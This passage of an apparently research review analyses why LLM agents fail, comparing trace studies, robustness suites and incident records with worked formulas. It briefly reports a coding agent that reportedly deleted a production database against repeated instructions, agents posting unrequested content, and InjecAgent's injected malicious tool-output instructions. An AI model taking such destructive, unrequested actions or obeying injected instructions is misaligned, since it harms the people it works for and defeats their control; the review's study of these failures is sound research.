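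The command-line figure depends heavily on the 1,197 unfinished or abnormal runs that Zhao and colleagues left out. In the 89 tasks they annotated, 75 of 1,869 planned runs (4%) were missing, compared with more than a third in the other 151 tasks. By keeping only tasks with a nearly complete set of runs, they removed most of the tasks on which the infrastructure often failed.

The earlier estimate of 38% counted all of the excluded runs as environment failures. To vary that assumption, let *w* be the fraction that we count, and leave the rest out. Let *F* be the number of failures among the 3,843 completed runs, or about 2,536 with the same failure rate (66%) and mix of causes as in the annotated runs. Then

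environment share = (0.094 × *F* + 1,197 × *w*) / (*F* + 1,197 × *w*).

The second row of the table uses only the 89 annotated tasks, and the rows below it apply the formula to the whole benchmark.

| Excluded runs counted as environment failures | Environment | Epistemic | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 58% | 33% |
| The 75 missing runs on the annotated tasks | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| A quarter of the 1,197 | 19% | 52% | 29% |
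| Half of the 1,197 | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| All of the 1,197 | 38% | 39% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues' account implies that infrastructure and the test software caused at least half of the abnormal endings. If so, the environment accounts for 27% to 38% of failures across the benchmark, roughly three to four times the published share.

Epistemic errors remain the largest group in every row, but only narrowly in the last. If 64% of the completed runs had failed instead of 66%, the environment would have accounted for as many failures as epistemic errors. Many of the excluded runs also reflect the reliability of one research setup, and a company's servers may be more or less reliable.

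### Vague requests and misread intent

The share of failures due to underspecified instructions ranges from 0% to 33%, partly because the definitions differ. Barke and colleagues' annotators had to name the missing item, while Tang and colleagues' judge only had to find that the agent had misinterpreted a request that left room for interpretation.

The two studies also distinguish vague requests from misread intent differently. In Barke and colleagues' study, an annotator can choose misread intent only if no required information was missing. In the coding-session study, one episode can have both labels. Excluding the misread-intent episodes that the judge blamed on an underspecified instruction brings the category closer to Barke and colleagues' definition and lowers its share from 27% to 15%.

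That 15% happens to match the rate in τ-bench, the only source in Barke and colleagues' study where a simulated user talks to the agent. Across their other three sources, misread intent was decisive in 7 of 131 runs, or 5%. A conversation gives the agent more statements to misinterpret and the user a chance to object. This pattern suggests misread intent is more common when a user is present, but the comparison within their study rests on only 13 cases.

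### Context loss and coordination

Context loss is rare as a separate label, at 2.8% of Cemri and colleagues' labels and 4.3% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cemri and colleagues count only unexpected truncation. Tang and colleagues' judge was supposed to choose context loss whenever the agent contradicted something clearly established earlier in the conversation, whether it had forgotten the point or had not consulted it.

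Even so, the judge chose instruction-following failure, its catch-all label, more than eight times as often. Many of the ignored instructions may have been in the developer's latest message, in which case no earlier context was lost. The upper figure of 41% counts every instruction-following failure as a context loss. The true share is very likely lower, but the published labels don't show by how much.

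The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' figure of 15% for specification neglect. Researchers could separate forgetting from ignoring by checking whether the text the model received at the decisive step still contained the requirement. If the scaffold had removed it, the failure would count as context loss. Otherwise, the agent had the information and did not use it.

Coordination breakdowns account for 5% to 21% of Cemri and colleagues' labels. Barke and colleagues have no separate category for these breakdowns, but in their checklist the longer name for "misinterpretation of tool output" includes "handoff failure". An agent that misreads another agent's results therefore gets the same label as one that misreads a search page. This category makes up about a third of failures in each of their three multi-agent sources, so coordination breakdowns could account for anywhere from none to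 about a third of those failures.

This category also accounts for 21% of failures on τ-bench, where the agent works alone, so much of it evidently doesn't require a second agent. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, by contrast, about 39% of failed groups had a right answer in the first round and lost it.

### Is misuse of available information the largest cause?

The finding most likely to hold generally is that agents fail mainly because they misuse information they have. Even by the lower figures, this is the largest of the six causes in all of Barke and colleagues' sources and in the coding sessions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* supports this with a different measure. It annotated 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those, or about 63% of all the runs, no agent acted on the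 evidence.

That measure has two weaknesses. An annotator who knows how a run ended can recognise contrary evidence more easily than an agent could during the run. Some of the runs also come from Who&When, as do the Magentic-One runs, so the measure does not provide fully independent support.

The command-line study supports the claim only if "available" includes facts the agent could have looked up. If it means only facts the agent had already received, misuse accounts for 23% of failures and lack of knowledge or skill for 33%. Cemri and colleagues' range of 15–74% is too wide to support or contradict the claim.

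On τ-bench, the result depends on how one groups the categories. Misinterpreted output and poor adherence account for 16 of the 39 failures. Missing information (13), missing tools (two) and an unreachable service (one) account for another 16. Many of the 13 are partly the agent's fault, because it could have asked the customer for the missing information.

Several other studies don't show misuse as the largest cause:

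- In Sun and colleagues' professional tasks, the most common causes were wrong strategies and gaps in domain knowledge, although the strategy category may contain some misuse.
- In Song and colleagues' medical tasks, nearly all failures came from incomplete retrieval, and a small change to the tool removed these failures for GPT-4.1.
- In Pitre and colleagues' debates, access to evidence roughly halved the failure rate on questions that needed several documents.
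- Shah and colleagues' bug reports mostly concern incompatible software.

The medical tasks and the debates are the clearest counterexamples to the claim, because giving agents access to more information prevented many failures in both. The bug reports provide little evidence for or against it, since they leave out most of the failures it concerns.

Benchmark design also raises the share of failures attributed to misused information. When the instructions are complete and the tools work, an agent that fails must usually have lacked ability or mishandled information that it had or could have found. Among the command-line failures that Zhao and colleagues did not attribute to the environment, 64% were epistemic. If the same proportion holds in deployment, and the environment or vague requests cause a fraction *x* of all failures there, epistemic errors would account for 0.64 × (1 − *x*) of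 the total. The environment and vague requests would together cause more failures than epistemic errors once *x* exceeded 39%. Counting only errors with information that the agent had already received lowers this threshold to about 21%.

No study measures *x* for deployed agents. But if all the excluded command-line runs count as environment failures, the environment alone accounts for 38%, just below the higher threshold. There is therefore good evidence that misuse of available information is the main cause of failure when instructions are complete and the tools work, provided that "available" includes what the agent could easily have checked. The evidence doesn't show that it is also the main cause when requests are vague or services are unreliable.

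## Do robustness tests perturb what causes failures in use?

The number of failures caused by vague requests or unreliable services depends on how often these conditions occur and how much they raise the failure rate. Studies that start from failed runs measure neither. Robustness tests measure how much a condition raises the failure rate by deliberately introducing it and comparing an agent's success with and without it.

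### What the tests change and how far success falls

Five test suites from 2026 cover the main kinds of perturbation. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) test agents with both faulty tools and reworded requests. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to tool output and to users' messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduces a single tool fault into each run. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses requests with missing or ambiguous parts.

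| Suite | Agents and tasks | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20 tasks such as booking a flight | Reworded requests | Success falls from 96.9% to 88.1% |
| | | Faults in about 17.5% of tool calls | 94–99% success, depending on the fault |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models on GAIA and 26 τ-bench tasks | Faults with a probability of 20% | Little change for most models |
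| | | New names and formats in the tools | Little change for most models |
| | | Paraphrased requests | Losses that vary widely between models |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 models on τ²-bench (customer service) | Noisy tool output | Success falls from 64% to 42% |
| | | Noisy user messages | From 64% to 56% |
| | The same models on VitaBench (everyday services) | Noisy tool output | From 41% to 32% |
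| | | Noisy user messages | From 41% to 33% |
| Kraishan | Six models, 24 tasks | A missing tool | Same end state as a fault-free run in 40% of trials |
| | | A timeout, renamed parameter or wrong value | Same end state in 59–60% |
| *AM-Bench* | Several models and scaffolds | A missing or ambiguous goal | Completion falls by 57 points |

The percentages for Wang and colleagues are averages over the 25 model settings in their results.

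In the first two suites, wording seems to matter more than faulty tools. Gupta's stronger rewording used synonyms and paraphrases, changed date formats, reordered requirements, and added irrelevant details and corrections. The decline corresponds to 14 more failures in 160 runs. But each of the 20 tasks was run eight times, so two badly affected tasks could produce the whole decline. The results for individual faults are even less certain, because the least harmful type (timeouts) and the most harmful (rate limits) differ by only four runs in 80. Gupta also reports declines of 7.5% and 10% under faults for two agent designs, which are hard to reconcile with the high success rates in the table.

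Rabanser and colleagues provide better evidence, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and report robustness as a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1).

Because the ratio can't exceed 1, it reflects chance declines but not chance improvements. An agent unaffected by a change will therefore average slightly below 1, so small differences in this score mean little. The researchers also caution that the faults and format changes they tested are only a subset of what agents encounter in practice.

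Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on τ²-bench, where noisy tools did three times as much harm as noisy users. The strength of the noise may explain this. They generated it with a language model, whose instructions they tuned to reduce a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. The 20.8% average decline they report (apparently relative to the original score) therefore doesn't estimate the loss under typical conditions. They name o3 as an example of the agent they tuned against, yet it lost only 13 points to tool noise on τ²-bench, compared with an average of 22. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise did almost equal harm, so the ranking also depends on the tasks.

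Among their five kinds of user noise, contradictory instructions did the most harm and ambiguous ones did little. *AM-Bench* shows a much larger effect for vague goals, with a 57-point decline in completion. Some of that decline reflects sensible behaviour, because an agent that stops to ask for missing information counts as not having completed the task. When a constraint was missing, completion was 0.5 points higher than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the check for that constraint, so a test that measured only completion would have missed the problem.

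Kraishan's results show why a test needs repeated runs with nothing changed. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task reached the same end state only 63% of the time. Every fault would seem to ruin at least 40% of the trials if they were compared with a single clean run, but only a missing tool clearly did harm relative to the 63% baseline. Kraishan's explanation is that retrying cannot restore a missing tool. However, the faults occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so some agents may have given up on a tool that was available again.

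### Which suspected causes the tests cover

Other suites cover narrower conditions. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), half of retries clear a timeout, but none clear a denied permission. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) covers seven types of fault, including stale context and contradictory evidence.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses incomplete versions of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reports that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) presents a benchmark of server and deployment tasks that varies how clearly a request identifies the intended action and its target.

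Tests of coordination are harder to find. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) divides earlier robustness research into work on users and work on tools, and has no category for communication between agents. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) lists one suite, MAS-FIRE, that injects faults into multi-agent systems. The paper's own experiment inserts a valid but wrong argument into a tool call and compares the result with a clean run of the same task.

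| Suspected cause | Conditions that the tests introduce | Examples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment failure during a run | Timeouts, rate limits, missing tools, renamed parameters, wrong or partial output | Gupta, Wang and colleagues, Kraishan | Often |
| Environment failure between runs | Restarts, deleted state, jobs that never start | – | Not at all |
| Underspecified instruction | Missing or ambiguous goals, targets, context and constraints | *AM-Bench*, *Ambig-SWE*, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | Often |
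| Misread intent | Paraphrases, irrelevant details, contradictions, changes of topic | Rabanser and colleagues, Gupta, Wang and colleagues | Often, but indirectly |
| Context loss | Redundant tool output, stale context | Wang and colleagues, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* | Rarely, and indirectly |
| Coordination breakdown | Faults in multi-agent systems | MAS-FIRE | Rarely |
| Misuse of available information | Wrong values that the agent could have checked, wrong arguments in its own calls | Kraishan, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* | Rarely, and indirectly |

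The coverage ratings compare only the suites named above. Mastouri and colleagues did restart and replace containers to see whether agents kept their state, but they were checking deployments for particular software faults.

The tests mostly change conditions outside the agent, but in most of the comparable trace studies, the largest group of failures involves information the agent already had or could have checked. When an agent ignores a clear instruction, as in many of Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, an experimenter has no obvious fault to reproduce. Some researchers exclude such failures on purpose. For example, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests faults in the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) but leaves out faults inside the model.

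Researchers could still vary circumstances that make these mistakes more likely. They could state a constraint, then add turns or irrelevant material before the agent has to apply it. If violations rose, they could check whether the model's input still contained the constraint, to distinguish misuse of available information from context loss. Song and colleagues did the reverse in a small test, repeating an operation with only the relevant data.

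Paraphrases are also an imperfect test of misread intent, because they check whether an agent responds consistently to different wordings of a clear request. The coding agent that answered a question about a slide by reformatting it might have made the same mistake with every paraphrase and still scored well for consistency.

### Why a test result is not a share of failures

A robustness test sets the condition meant to trigger a failure, while a label in a trace study usually describes the agent's error. The same run can therefore count as a tool fault in a robustness test and as the agent's mistake in a trace study.

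Kraishan's experiment shows how this can happen. The first three faults produced an explicit error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list with one item missing. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
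|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

In 41% of the trials with a wrong value, the agent apparently accepted it. Suppose the tool reports more fuel than a car's tank can hold, and the agent uses this number to plan a journey. Barke and colleagues' annotators could not call this a system failure, because there was no explicit error signal. They might call it a misinterpretation of tool output, since the agent could have noticed that the number was impossible. A trace study would attribute the failure to the agent even though the experimenter introduced the wrong value.

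If a list has lost an item and nothing else in the trace reveals this, an annotator may find no mistake until the agent gives a wrong answer. *SSCBench* (2026) emphasises that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome but give the agent different information. Later tool calls may reveal the error in time for the agent to prevent harm, only after the harm is done, or never. A trace study needs to distinguish these cases to determine whether the agent misused available information, but a test that records only the fault and the outcome can't distinguish them.

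Many tests also leave the agent a way to succeed. Wang and colleagues kept the tasks in *AgentNoiseBench* solvable so that they could attribute failures to the agent's fragility. In trace studies, however, an environment failure is often an obstacle the agent could not get past. A large effect of tool noise in the benchmark is therefore evidence that agents handle bad conditions poorly, but it doesn't show how often the environment makes a task impossible.

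Bug reports are also hard to compare with injection tests. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* distinguishes a fault, such as a misconfigured server, from the service failure it produces, such as a late or malformed reply. Injection tests usually imitate the service failure, but Shah and colleagues counted the underlying software faults, and a single fault could produce several kinds of service failure.

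Robustness tests can, however, check explanations that trace studies suggest. Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs responded to error signals far more often than failed ones. In Kraishan's trials, noticing a problem raised the odds of recovery (reaching the expected end state) by about half within each type of fault. When Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the increase shrank to 29% and could have been due to chance (p = 0.098). The overall recovery rates, 55.6% for agents that noticed a problem and 55.7% for those that didn't, are misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least harmful to the end state. This measure of recovery also misses some harm, since an agent can tell the user a wrong value without changing the environment.

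Telling agents to check every tool result didn't help. In one pair of Claude models, the instruction changed the share of problems noticed by only 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, neither of which was statistically significant. Extra reasoning didn't help either. Across three pairs of models, the share of problems noticed was 9 points lower for the reasoning models than for their ordinary versions. The reasoning models changed their next action 10 points more often, but there was no difference in recovery. Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning doesn't protect against noise, but their published scores only partly support this. On τ²-bench, tool noise reduced success by about 31% in relative terms for reasoning models and 38% for the others, while on search tasks success fell more for the reasoning models.

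### From the effect of a condition to its share of failures

If the conditions don't overlap, a short formula connects the two kinds of study. Let *r₀* be the failure rate in runs without any of the conditions, *fᵢ* the fraction of runs with condition *i*, and *rᵢ* the failure rate in those runs. The overall failure rate is

*R* = *r₀* + Σ *fᵢ* (*rᵢ* − *r₀*),

and the condition's share of all failures is

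share of condition *i* = *fᵢ* (*rᵢ* − *r₀*) / *R*.

This share represents the failures that would disappear if nobody encountered the condition and the affected runs then failed at the base rate. Suppose agents fail in 30% of ordinary runs. Tool faults occur in 5% of runs and raise the failure rate to 60%, while vague requests occur in 40% and raise it to 45%. For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| | Runs | Failures | Failures at the base rate | Failures the condition adds | Share of all failures |
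|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fault | 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 4% |
| Vague request | 400 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 16% |
| Neither | 550 | 165 | 165 | – | – |
| All runs | 1,000 | 375 | 300 (80%) | 75 | 20% |

In a robustness test on these agents, tool faults would raise the failure rate by 30 points and vague requests by 15. But vague requests cause four times as many failures in use, because they are eight times as common. The other 80% of failures would happen even without tool faults or vague requests, so testing for those two problems would not explain them.

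A trace study could produce a third set of numbers, depending on how annotators assign blame. If they blamed the request in every failed run that began with a vague request, they would attribute 48% of failures (180 of 375) to vague requests, although two-thirds of those runs would have failed anyway. If they always blamed the agent's error, they might attribute almost no failures to vague requests.

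The published suites estimate how much failures rise, but researchers choose how strong each change is. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives more detailed estimates for vague requests, measuring which kinds of missing information are associated with success in 700 underspecified software tasks. Estimates of how often each problem occurs are much scarcer. In an audit of coding benchmarks, *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE (25.7%) as underspecified. It counts a task if the instructions omit a requirement that most models with passing attempts also skip. This figure covers only one benchmark, whose creators wrote and reviewed the instructions, and real users may well write vaguer ones.

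The share of runs with a tool fault can be much higher than the share of calls that fail, because a run can make several calls. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* points out that longer tasks are more likely to meet a fault when the probability applies to each step. The faults in Gupta's test affected about 17.5% of calls. If they occurred independently, about 33% of scheduling tasks, which averaged 2.1 calls, and 65% of travel tasks, which averaged 5.4, would meet at least one. At an error rate of 1% per call, only about 5% of the travel tasks would.

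In 78 (20%) of Kraishan's 384 trials without an injected fault, the tool call selected for comparison still returned an error, such as a message about authentication or an insufficient balance. Agents may have caused some of these errors, so the 20% isn't an estimate of how often tools malfunction.

Even without frequencies, the formula limits how many failures tool noise could cause. Tool noise raised the failure rate on τ²-bench from about 36% to 58%. If noise of this strength affected every run, it would account for about 38% of failures, because the agents already failed often without it. On VitaBench, it would account for 14%. Based on the τ²-bench results, noisy requests would have to be about three times as common as noisy tools to cause more failures. Based on the VitaBench results, they would have to be only 1.2 times as common.

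These shares would change as agents improved. If the base failure rate in the worked example fell from 30% to 10%, and each condition still added the same number of percentage points, tool faults would account for 9% of failures and vague requests for 34%. Conditions outside the agent could therefore account for a larger share of failures even if they occurred no more often. But they might also add fewer percentage points, since a more capable agent might cope better with faults and ask more useful questions.

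The formula also doesn't apply directly when a vague request and a tool fault occur together, because their combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A test changes one thing at a time, but people may give vague instructions mostly for large or unfamiliar tasks. Making those requests clearer might not bring their failure rate down to that of ordinary runs.

### Comparisons with failures in the field

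Few studies compare tests directly with real failures. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to September 2026. They then checked how much of the registry is covered by InjecAgent, a test that places a malicious instruction in a tool's output and records whether the agent follows it.

InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases, which combine 17 user tools with 62 attacks. Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to the 12 types of system in their registry and found that they cover only three: assistants for companies (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent case, but the registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as destructive commands and posts nobody asked the agent to publish. In one record, a coding agent on Replit reportedly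 deleted a production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

Some of the 92 involve physical systems such as robots. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 describe actual harm, and 34 of those (42%) had no attacker. The registry contains only disclosed events, so the 42% doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records. One curator decided the labels, and a second reviewer could see them while checking. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

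The gap they found is still informative, because every failure in InjecAgent involves an attacker. But InjecAgent is a security test, and its designers never intended it to cover ordinary mistakes. The registry paper recommends tests that vary the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover. The robustness suites above vary some of these, but Kumar and colleagues didn't audit those suites.

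*Coding Agents Are Guessing* instead builds its tests from incidents. Within each of its 69 groups of tasks, the wording changes while the environment and the correct action stay the same. Across five setups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was ambiguous. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. Building tests from incidents ensures that the conditions resemble ones that have caused trouble, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are, because the experimenters choose how many tasks of each kind to include.

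Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present a method that calculates, after each session, an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a type of failure not seen in any earlier one. A developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough. The chance that the limit was ever below the true probability is at most 5%, even if the developer checks it after every session.

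They applied the method to 4,961 coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol identified and described the failures, and automatic grouping sorted its descriptions into 538 types. The probability that the next session would contain a new type of failure began at about 15%, the overall failure rate, because every type is new at first. It fell slowly to below 10%. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the probability was under 10%.

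The slow decline depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the failures. About 15% of the sessions (roughly 740) failed, so the average type covers fewer than one and a half of them. With broader categories, new types would run out much sooner, as they did in Pitre and colleagues' resampling test. Language models produced the labels, and the researchers assumed that sessions with a success score of 70 or more contained no failure. The method counts all new failures equally, even rare but catastrophic ones.

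Li and colleagues also extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use. They weight each result by how common its task is in use, divided by how common it is in the test. The same approach could use a robustness suite's results to estimate failure rates in real use. If tool faults occur in 5% of real runs but in half of the test runs, a failure with a fault would count as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a failure without one as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. To calculate these weights, a developer would need to know how often each condition occurs in real use, which the published studies don't show. Weighting also can't correct for a condition that the test never includes, such as a restart that deletes the agent's conversation.
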